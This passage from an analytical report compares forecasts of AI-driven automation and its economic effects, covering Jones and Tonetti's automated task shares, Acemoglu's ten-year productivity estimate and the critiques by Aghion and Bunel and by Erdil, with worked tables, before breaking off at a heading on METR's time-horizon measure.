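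Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model overconfident because it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Using a range of values for each would have made early dates more probable in the model, even with the same central guess about algorithmic progress.

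## The share of US work automated since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They count machines of any kind, from combine harvesters to payroll software, so most of this automation has nothing to do with AI. Unlike forecasts based on brains, this method does not require an estimate of how much computation human work needs. If the share keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 100% around 2052. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, people will still be doing 1% of all tasks in 2196.

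### What Jones and Tonetti count

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a fixed list of tasks. Workers or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. The automation rate, *x*, is again the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over in a year:

*x* = (yearly rise in the automated share) / (share not yet automated)

The automated share measures what machines actually do, not what they could do. If half of all farms have mechanised a task, it counts as half automated. All tasks have equal weight, and only those that existed in 1950 are included. Tilling the soil, for example, is one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti treat newer activities, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, as new ways of doing old tasks. This keeps the list from growing, but it is in tension with the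 estimate by Autor and colleagues that most current US employment is in tasks added since 1940. Machines could do 100% of the tasks on such a list while people still had plenty of work that it describes badly or not at all.

The table shows the series for private business. The two middle columns follow from the automated shares, and the last column shows the share of income that goes to owners of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) rather than to workers.

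| Year | Automated share of tasks | Points gained per year since the previous date | Automation rate since the previous date | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | | | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 0.88 | 1.6% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 0.68 | 1.9% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 0.39 | 1.7% | 42% |

The share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to four fifths. Capital's share of income rose only seven percentage points in 73 years, and at that pace it would need another 600 years to reach 100%. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the two measures differ because machines improve quickly. A task becomes cheap once machines do it, so firms spend a shrinking share of their money on it, and capital's share of income holds up only because machines keep taking over more tasks.

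Automation rates also differ between sectors. They average 1.6% a year in retail, 2.0% in agriculture, 2.4% in car manufacturing, 3.2% in software publishing and 4.2% in computers and electronics. The figures for agriculture start in 1950 and the others cover 1987 to 2017. Machines recently did about half of the tasks in retail and more than 85% in computers and electronics. If these average rates continued, machines would do 95% of the tasks in computers and electronics in the early 2040s and 95% of those in retail around 2160.

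### Four curves through the same figures

The projections below are this report's calculations from Jones and Tonetti's figures, not Jones and Tonetti's own forecasts. Two are straight lines, one through the 1950 and 2023 values and the other through the 2000 and 2023 values. The third uses Hanson's bell curve of task difficulty, which assumes that whatever drives automation grows exponentially. The fourth keeps the automation rate at 1.7%.

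| Curve | 1975 (estimate: 55%) | 2000 (estimate: 72%) | Reaches 95% | Reaches 99% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line since 1950 | 49% | 66% | 2044 | 2050 | 2052 |
| Straight line since 2000 | 62% | 72% | 2059 | 2069 | 2072 |
| Bell curve | 50% | 68% | 2065 | 2103 | Never |
| Constant automation rate | 56% | 71% | 2102 | 2196 | Never |

The constant rate fits the past best, missing the estimates for 1975 and 2000 by about one point each, while the straight line since 1950 misses them by six. The automated share rose 0.88 points a year in the first period and 0.39 in the last, so a forecaster who uses the 73-year average assumes the pace will jump by two thirds. The line since 2000 avoids this assumption, but extended back to 1950, it gives an automated share of 52%.

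A curve that fits the past well may still be wrong about the last tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, a constant rate corresponds to tasks with no upper limit on complexity, and a straight line to tasks with one. A forecaster who thinks human work has a maximum difficulty therefore has a reason to expect the rate to rise eventually, even if it has been constant so far.

Differences between sectors also give a reason to expect the rate to fall. Suppose that half of the remaining tasks are in sectors where machines take over 4% of the remaining tasks each year, and half are in sectors where they take over 1%. The average rate starts at 2.5%. After 50 years, most of the tasks left are in the slower sectors, and the average has dropped to about 1.5%, although the rate within each group has not changed. US private business also combines faster and slower sectors, so its rate could decline without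 any change in technology. But the rate within software publishing rose substantially over the period, and if the same happens in other sectors, the overall rate will rise.

New data would narrow the range of dates only slowly. By 2035, the straight line since 1950 gives 89%, while the other three curves give between 84% and 87%. A careful measurement that year could therefore rule out the earliest date, but it would struggle to separate the other three, which reach 95% between 2059 and 2102.

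### Why automation may add little to output

Jones and Tonetti focus mainly on economic growth, and they argue that machines could take over most tasks without raising output much. As in Korinek and Suh's model, production requires every task, so the slow tasks done by people, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links," limit output.

How much weak links matter depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number that measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, extra work on one task is useless without more of the others, like left shoes without right ones. At one or above, an unlimited amount of a single task would be enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti assume a value between these extremes. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. If the elasticity is σ, GDP is multiplied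 by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work accounts for one third, which is half of all payments to labour.

| Elasticity | GDP gain from unlimited software | GDP gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At 0.5, the calculation works like adding up the time in a commute. If a third of the journey time is spent on a train and the train becomes instantaneous, the traveller still needs the other two thirds, and can make at most one and a half times as many trips. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain of 50% would add four to five percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary by historical standards, but growth would then fall back.

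The best evidence that the elasticity between tasks is below one comes from computers. Computing power has grown enormously, yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than firms' use of it grew, as one would expect if computers can't easily replace the other inputs to production. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, most of which estimate that elasticity at between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between capital and labour is an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

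However, this evidence doesn't determine the number precisely. The January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses 0.5, citing a literature survey by Gechert and colleagues for typical estimates around that level. The March version cites the same survey for an average of 0.3 and uses that instead. A critique from July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), quotes a value of 0.2, at which unlimited cognitive work would add only 11% to GDP. Without any new information about AI, the estimated benefit of automating all cognitive work has fallen from 50% to 18% to 11% in half a year.

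For forecasting human-level AI, GDP is a poor gauge of how many tasks machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited machine productivity in 95% of them multiplies output by only about 3.6. Employment can also mislead. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

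### Three ways automation could end

The record since 1950 doesn't show whether machines will ever do everything, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities:

- Machines take over all tasks by some date. Capital's share of income then rises to 100% and growth explodes.
- A few tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with 5% of tasks and simulate it with 3%. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is about 0.5% a year, and workers receive nearly all income.
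- The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never gets there. Capital's share of income stays at a little over a third.

Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades are running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated house and looking after a confused patient with dementia at night.

Although these end points are very different, output per person is almost the same in all three simulations for the next 75 years if automation follows its historical pattern. In each simulation, growth rises slowly to about 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth (19% in the January version).

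The paths of the three simulations agree for so long because they differ only in how hard the last few tasks are for machines. For all other tasks, they use the same description of difficulty, fitted to the record from 1950 to 2023. At a constant rate of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people would fall from 19% in 2023 to 3% around 2132. The rate rises in the model, so the share reaches 3% sooner, but for most of this century machines are taking over the same tasks in all three simulations, and whether they can do the final 3% does not yet affect the results.

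The paths therefore agree for so long partly because of the assumptions Jones and Tonetti chose. If they had assumed that machines could never do a much larger group of tasks, such as most care work, the paths would have separated earlier. But the result shows that decades of steady growth would be compatible with machines eventually doing every task. Someone who tracked only output might still be unable to tell in the 2090s whether that would happen.

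### Asking ChatGPT about 1957

No statistical agency has recorded what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each sector, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. In their published instructions for car manufacturing, they ask it for 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens. They then ask what percentage of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and average the answers.

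Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their measurement is rough, calling it "heroic". In the January version, they warned that ChatGPT's estimates were the weakest part of their results, and the March version is still marked preliminary. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, and slides for a January 2026 talk also list Google's Gemini as a check.

The printed instructions for ChatGPT could probably be improved. The ones for car manufacturing refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, apparently because Jones and Tonetti adapted them from the instructions for agriculture. They also specify 100 tasks, although the description above them gives the number as 150.

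A more serious worry is that the smoothness of the series may be an artifact of ChatGPT's estimates. Good sources on how far American car factories had automated a particular task in 1957 and in 1967 must be rare. A language model that has to give numbers anyway may well produce a plausible gradual rise. If this happened for many tasks, the near-constant automation rate would partly reflect a generic pattern of automation rather than the history of those tasks, and that constancy is the main reason to prefer the slowest of the four curves.

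Even modest errors matter a great deal. Suppose that the true share in 2023 was five points lower or higher than 81%, while the figure for 1950 was right:

| Automated share in 2023 | Straight line since 1950 reaches 100% | Constant rate reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 2064 | 2135 |
| 81% | 2052 | About 2100 |
| 86% | 2042 | 2071 |

Jones and Tonetti test a larger error by halving the automation rate. If the automated share started at 33% in 1950, it would then be about 64% in 2023 and would not reach 95% until around 2255.

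Jones and Tonetti don't calculate these dates, but they do report how halving the automation rate would change their account of past growth. Their main historical finding is that machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Without any new automation after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of growth that doesn't come from using more capital or labour. Halving the automation rate reduces the machines' minimum lead from 3.6 points to 0.1, and makes it negative for software publishing. Most of what Jones and Tonetti say about the past therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate being roughly right.

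Jones and Tonetti's growth projections also depend on the automation rate. In their model, automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. They summarise the strength of this loop in a single number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. They get 0.95 for private business, which implies that growth would climb very slowly to 19% a year if the human share shrinks towards zero. Halving the automation rate in their approximate formula gives about 0.6 and long-run growth of between 1% and 2%. In the January version of the paper, with the same automation rate but an elasticity of 0.5, the number was 1.4 and growth exploded.

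### Expert ratings of 832 kinds of job

An earlier study, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson, 2019), used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Scholl and Hanson wanted to test the claim, then common in the press and in politics, that automation could soon eliminate many jobs. Hanson recalls in *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the moderator of a Democratic presidential debate in October 2019 cited an estimate that about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation within ten years.

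Hanson explains the test's logic in a later post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*. If a new kind of technology such as deep learning were driving a revolution, the total amount of automation should grow faster, and different kinds of jobs should become automated. If neither happens, the revolution hasn't begun.

Scholl and Hanson tried to predict how automated each job was. Pay, employment and two published ratings of how vulnerable jobs are to automation together explained only about 15% of the variation. The 25 most useful features in O*NET, a database that describes American occupations, explained about 55%. These features were consistent with traditional kinds of automation, and the same ones predicted automation throughout the twenty years studied. Jobs had changed in ways that made them better suited to these older kinds of automation. Scholl and Hanson found no sign of a revolution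 in either the amount or the pattern of automation.

Scholl and Hanson's data, which come from people's ratings, support Jones and Tonetti's picture of steady automation. But a rating of how automated a job is can't be converted into a share of tasks, so the data can't confirm the 1.7% figure. Their finding that the pattern stayed the same is more informative than their finding about the amount of automation, because a new technology could change which jobs are affected well before it shows up in the totals.

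Scholl and Hanson also found that increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment, and concluded that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes. That conclusion is too strong, because their data cover two decades of gradual automation, in which workers had time to move to other tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, gradual automation raises wages but very fast automation makes them collapse, so workers could do well for twenty years and still have reason to worry that faster automation would lower their wages in the next five.

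### If AI breaks the trend

One objection to all of these projections is that AI may be unlike earlier machines. A combine harvester can only harvest, so automating other tasks means inventing other machines, but AI systems increasingly apply what they have learned from one task to others. Bayesian Investor argues that AI became able to do this about a decade ago but hadn't yet grown enough to affect Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. Scholl and Hanson's data end in 2019, before language models were widely used.

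Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever tasks economic growth needs, including physical ones. He thinks robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. If he is right, the elasticity will stop mattering much, because energy or some other resource will limit growth instead of human labor. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

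This argument is much weaker for physical tasks than for cognitive ones. Progress in language models gives good reason to doubt that automation of cognitive tasks will stay at a rate of 1.7%. It is weaker evidence about physical tasks such as electrical work in old houses, and robots were still slower than people at folding laundry when Erdil made his forecast.

Jones and Tonetti have answered the objection in two ways. In the January version, they assumed that AI makes research 25% more productive, on top of the automation already in the model. With that boost, output per person after 20 years was 22% above the old trend, compared with 4% without it. They admitted that the 25% was somewhat arbitrary.

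The March version uses a bolder scenario in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which have improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The infinite income is a sign that the model's equations stop making sense, not a serious prediction. By May, Jones was showing a version of this scenario in which growth reaches 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then.

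The claim that output looks similar for 75 years, whatever the end point, therefore holds only if AI continues the historical pattern. In the faster scenario, whether people remain essential for a few tasks affects output within about 35 years.

Automation could outpace the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, although they describe the two as extremes, with the truth probably somewhere in between. The fast scenario is based on the computer industry, which automated quickly using the specialised machines and software of 1987 to 2017, so its record is no upper limit on what general-purpose AI could do. If the whole private sector had switched in 2023 to the industry's average rate, automating 4.2% of remaining tasks each year, machines would do 95% of tasks by about 2055. To reach 95% by 2030, in line with Bayesian Investor's expectations, they would have to take over about 19% of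 the remaining tasks each year, which is 11 times the historical rate and more than four times the computer industry's.

At the 19% rate, machines would gain more than three percentage points in the first year, compared with a third of a point at the old rate, so even a rough update of the series should reveal the change. But Bayesian Investor's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, while the series measures what firms have automated. AT&T took six decades to replace all its operators after mechanical switches had matched them. If other firms took even a quarter as long to adopt AI, machines could have the abilities he expects in 2030 while the automated share was still close to its 2023 level.

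## A ten-year forecast from the tasks AI can do today

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) made an influential low estimate of AI's economic effects in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He started from the tasks AI could do or speed up in 2023 and estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of US work within ten years, raising productivity by no more than 0.66%. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain about ten times as large. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) objects to the method itself, because a list of what AI can do now leaves out whatever it learns to do in the next ten years.

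### From 20% of tasks to 0.66%

Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

productivity gain = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

For example, if tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, costs across the economy fall by 0.5%.

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | Ratings of tasks by GPT-4, with occupations weighted by total wages |
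| Exposed work that AI can do profitably | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Affected work | 4.6% | 20% × 23% |
| Labour cost saved on affected tasks | 27% | Average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | US industry accounts |
| Total cost saved on affected tasks | 14.4% | 27% × 53.5% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

The last figure is for total factor productivity, not GDP. GDP rises by more, because firms invest more when they become more productive. If capital grows in proportion to productivity, the GDP gain is 1.16% over ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation, it is 1.4% to 1.56%. Critics often confuse the two. Erdil writes that Acemoglu expects economic output to grow by 0.7%, but the draft abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71% as the gain in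 productivity.

Acemoglu then lowers his estimate, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He classes about 27% of exposed work as hard, meaning it has no clear measure of success, as with advising or caring for someone. He guesses that AI saves 7% of labour costs on hard tasks, which is half the smaller of the savings found in the two experiments. This reduces the productivity gain to 0.53% and the GDP gain to about 0.9%. A forecast of "under 1%" is therefore correct for GDP only in this version of the estimate.

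He leaves out new tasks, improvements to machines that already do a task, and any transformation of science, which he thinks unlikely within ten years. He also ignores slow adoption, which would make the gain even smaller.

His ten-year forecast of 4.6% is low even compared with ordinary automation. According to Jones and Tonetti, machines of all kinds take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so they would take over 4.6% in less than three years. The comparison is rough, because Jones and Tonetti weight every task equally and he includes tasks that AI only speeds up. But it suggests that he expects AI to add fairly little to the automation that has been going on since at least 1950.

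### How the exposure ratings were made

The 20% comes from data in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) on the 19,265 tasks in O*NET, the US database of occupations. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. If ChatGPT alone could do this, the task counted as directly exposed. If it would take extra software built around the model, the task counted as exposed through applications. All other tasks counted as unexposed.

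The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so most had probably never done the jobs involved. An early version of GPT-4 also rated the tasks.

| Tasks counted as exposed | Human ratings | GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Directly exposed | 15% | 14% |
| Directly exposed, plus half of those that need extra software | 31% | 35% |
| Directly exposed, plus all of those that need extra software | 47% | 56% |

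The totals are similar, but GPT-4 and the human raters often chose different tasks. They agreed about direct exposure in 81% of cases, compared with about 75% if each had picked 15% of tasks at random. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, but it rose to 0.65 when tasks that need extra software also counted.

Acemoglu took his 20% from a related index, not from the figures in the table. It is an index in which GPT-4 estimated how much of each task AI could affect, in steps of 25%, and he counted only tasks rated at 75% or 100%. His saving of 27% is what experiments found when people used real tools, but it looks low for tasks in which AI could affect most of the work. If AI saved half of the labour cost, his formula would give a productivity gain of 1.2%.

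Eloundou and colleagues state that they make no prediction about timing, and Acemoglu added the ten-year period. The ratings look ahead a little because they include software that nobody had built yet, but they assume that this software uses a language model from early 2023. For instance, under the rating instructions, summarising a document of more than 2,000 words requires extra software.

### Whether 23% is a ten-year figure

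Acemoglu bases his estimate of the share of exposed work that AI can do profitably on *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which compares the cost of building computer vision systems with the wages of people who do visual tasks. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and they spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A machine that did the checking would save $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run.

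Svanberg and colleagues found that US firms could profitably automate tasks accounting for 23% of the wages paid for visual work. Acemoglu describes this as the share that firms can automate within ten years, but the figure is based on costs at the time of the study, and Svanberg and colleagues modelled falling costs separately. Acemoglu notes that the share could reach 30% if costs fell by 10% a year, which he considers quite aggressive. Aghion and Bunel take a figure of about 50% from the same study's projections, assuming that costs fall by 22% a year. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, the share would already be 88%.

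With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, a share of 50% gives a productivity gain of 1.4%, and 88% gives 2.5%.

The right share for language models isn't obvious, but it is probably well above 23%, because thousands of firms already use the same few models, which spreads the cost of building them much more widely than in the bakery example. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues instead that language models resemble computer vision, because adapting a system to each business is expensive. Acemoglu had no direct estimate to use, and he acknowledges that extending the vision figure to other tasks was a significant step.

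A newer paper by some of the same researchers, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), finds a lower share for individual firms. In their model, firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They estimate that automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the wages paid for visual work, and that most of the saving comes from partial automation, because the last few points of accuracy cost disproportionately more than the first. The share again rises sharply when many firms share a system.

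### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel changed three of Acemoglu's four basic inputs. They kept the fourth, labour's share of costs, but they give it as 57%, while his published paper has 53.5%.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed work that AI can do profitably | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
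| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The reported estimate is 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Together, the changes multiply the forecast by ten, though none of them alone multiplies it by more than three.

Their 50% is an improvement, since it allows costs to fall over the ten years. Their 40% is debatable. They include an experiment where programmers finished a task 56% faster, which Acemoglu had set aside because the task was unusually well suited to the tool. They also use a later result from the customer service study he used, where the gain had grown from 14% in the first month to about 25%.

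Aghion and Bunel's largest change, raising the exposed share from Acemoglu's 20% to 60%, is also their weakest. The 60% comes from a study that used a looser meaning of exposure, rating the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks. Work that is exposed only in this sense should on average bring smaller savings, but Aghion and Bunel apply the full 40% to all of it. With Acemoglu's 20% and their other three inputs, the gain is 2.3% over ten years.

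They also compare AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points a year when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and in the US it rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. These figures make 0.68 points look reasonable for AI, but the comparison assumes that AI is as important as those technologies. *AI Economics* (2026) reports a still higher estimate from Anthropic, which applied the same accounting framework to records of how people use its Claude models and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

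### Erdil's case against a frozen list

Erdil accepts that Acemoglu's result is reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. But he expects AI in ten years to do many things current systems can't do at all, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from those. He gives three examples of people who judged AI's future by the AI of their time.

In 2013 Frey and Osborne, who estimated how susceptible jobs were to computerisation, wrote that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Language models now do many tasks although nobody understands their internal computations. Erdil adds that clear criteria for success still matter, but now because they make it easier to train a model by rewarding correct answers.

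Later in the decade, the most successful systems learned from labelled examples, and the book *Prediction Machines* described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Erdil thinks that programs that write and draw overturned this view. That is a little harsh, since language models learn by predicting text. The book's description has proved more accurate than most people's ideas of what low-cost prediction could be used for.

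His third example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, showing what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025. Ng was describing the AI of 2016, not making a forecast, but a forecaster who extended the table by ten years would have missed most of what happened.

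Erdil chose these examples with hindsight, and forecasters have also made the opposite error. Moravec, for example, expected robots to be dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010. New abilities do appear, but they are often not the ones people expected.

Adding tasks to the list is also not enough to produce a large forecast. If AI could do every task in the economy, but only 23% of them profitably, and the savings per task stayed the same, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 3.3%. For a much larger gain, AI would also have to become cheaper to apply and do more of each task. Erdil presumably expects both, but his examples only concern which tasks AI can do.

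### A forecast from the brain's algorithm

For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that they are possible with limited resources. He estimates that a neural network could do any cognitive task that people can do if its developers had:

- 10^15 FLOP a second to run it;
- 10^24 FLOP to train it, roughly what a brain performs in its first 30 years;
- as much training data as a person takes in during life;
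- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

Developers already have the first three for most tasks, so Erdil concludes that they lack the algorithm. Evolution found one that fits into a genome, and physical limits suggest that its search took much less than 10^45 FLOP. He assumes that the total computation developers will need to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what they have used so far and 10^45 FLOP.

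If they have used 10^*s* FLOP and that total grows by *g* orders of magnitude by 2030, then

chance of success by 2030 = *g*/(45 − *s*)

Erdil expects the total to grow about a thousandfold, so *g* is 3. He puts *s* between 26 and 30, which gives a probability of 16% to 20%. He uses 20%, then halves it to 10% because the model may be wrong. But he says the true probability should be significantly higher than 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation for training and running the AI.

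The result depends on where the range ends. The table shows the chance of success by 2030 before Erdil's discount.

| Most computation the search could need | 10^26 FLOP used so far | 10^30 FLOP used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP | 33% | 60% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 21% | 30% |
| 10^45 FLOP | 16% | 20% |
| 10^50 FLOP | 13% | 15% |

Erdil himself remarks that evolution needed much less than 10^45 FLOP, which is a reason to lower the limit and raise the probability. But evolution may have succeeded on Earth by luck, as in the selection effect Xu and Shulman considered. In that case, a search could need more than 10^45 FLOP.

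The assumption that the probability is spread evenly across orders of magnitude matters more. If the probability is instead highest at the start of the range and declines steadily to zero at 10^45, the chance by 2030 rises from 20% to 36%. If the probability starts at zero and increases steadily, the chance falls to 4%. If every additional FLOP is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the chance is about one in a trillion. That last version is hard to believe because it puts nearly all of the probability just below the upper limit. But Erdil has no evidence about the shape of the distribution, and he calls the even spread a conservative way to handle that uncertainty.

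His method is also an extrapolation. With *s* at 30, each tenfold increase in computation adds 6.7 percentage points, just as extending Hanson's survey in a straight line adds a fixed number of points each year. Halving the result to account for model uncertainty is also questionable, since a wrong model's estimate could as easily be too low as too high.

Erdil concedes that ordinary extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. This concession matters a lot for forecasts of a few years, which mostly concern such tasks, but less for Acemoglu's ten-year forecast.

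The two approaches also lead to different forecasts of which tasks AI will do next. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations that depend on scientific skills were less exposed than others. Erdil expects AI to do well at scientific reasoning, because evolution put little pressure on people to become efficient at it. METR's researchers described a speed-up at Anthropic, where AI models were helping to develop AI, and this fits Erdil's view. But much of that work is programming, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as highly exposed, so the speed-up fits their findings too.

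### Why Erdil also expects to wait decades

Seven weeks later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI automates all remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. In the first of his two essays he argues against economists who expect little from AI, and in the second against AI researchers who expect almost everything within a few years.

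The probabilities are compatible. If the thousandfold growth by 2030 continued at the same pace, the even spread would give about a one-in-three chance by 2035 and a one-in-two chance by about 2040, before discounting for model uncertainty.

The second essay also sets a higher bar, because automating all remote work takes enough machines to do it everywhere, while a single machine that matches a person is enough to show that AI can do the work. Erdil expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips performed about 4 × 10^21 FLOP a second, which he estimates is equivalent to only four million brains. He calculates that in 20 years AI will have about ten times the computing power of all human brains if prices keep falling and the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing.

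His other argument extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to about $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what people worldwide earn for work they could do remotely. If revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. If it kept growing by the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, getting there would take centuries. Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

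That percentage has a large effect on the date. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. With no slowdown, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, they take 26 years, and if it falls by half, they take 127. Erdil's main evidence for a slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

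This argument fits poorly with his first essay, which warned against relying on AI's current rate of change. He can answer that a forecast based on revenue, unlike one based on Acemoglu's list, doesn't require assuming which tasks AI will do. But current revenue still depends on what AI can do now, so a sudden new ability could break this trend too. He partly allows for that by giving a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months without much more computing power.

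Erdil also gives different dates for different events. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median was 40 years until AI could automate 99% of remote jobs, while Cotra's was 13 and Kokotajlo's was 4. In March 2025, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected US economic growth to take at least 30 to 35 years to exceed 5% a year. The 2040 date that Patel reports is for full automation. Only the 40-year and 20-year estimates are for nearly the same event, and his expected wait fell by half between them.

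### The forecast two years on

Acemoglu's paper appeared in a printed journal issue in 2025. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI* gives his forecast as 1.1% to 1.6% more GDP over ten years. It also quotes him on the new tasks for people to do with AI, which he thinks are missing: "I don't think we know those yet." In the paper, he argues that larger productivity gains will probably depend on such tasks. Most of his critics have either kept his formula and changed the inputs, as Aghion and Bunel did, or rejected the idea that today's abilities are a good guide, as Erdil did.

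We can't yet tell from national productivity figures which estimate is closer. Acemoglu's implies a total gain of about 0.13% after two years, which is too small to detect when US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947. Aghion and Bunel's implies about 1.4% over the same period, which would be easier to detect, but a gain of that size could have many other causes.

The inputs are easier to check. The instruction about 2,000-word documents is clearly out of date. One of the two experiments behind the 27% saving tested GPT-3.5 on writing tasks that take 20 to 30 minutes. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best systems often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Raters answering Eloundou and colleagues' questions about today's AI would almost certainly find more than 20% of work exposed, at least outside physical jobs. Progress on the other inputs is less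 clear, and Li and colleagues' low estimate for individual firms suggests that profitability could still limit automation. If Acemoglu's figure proves right in 2034, this will probably be because firms found AI expensive to adapt or were slow to use it, rather than because AI could affect only a fifth of their work.

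## The length of tasks AI systems complete

Acemoglu based his list of tasks on what AI could do in 2023, so it goes out of date whenever AI learns a new one. The nonprofit METR measures how fast AI's abilities are growing. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI system fails half the time. This length, the 50% time horizon, rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If the trend continues, before 2030 AI will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year. The time horizon doesn't measure how much of all human work those tasks represent.

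### How METR computes the horizon

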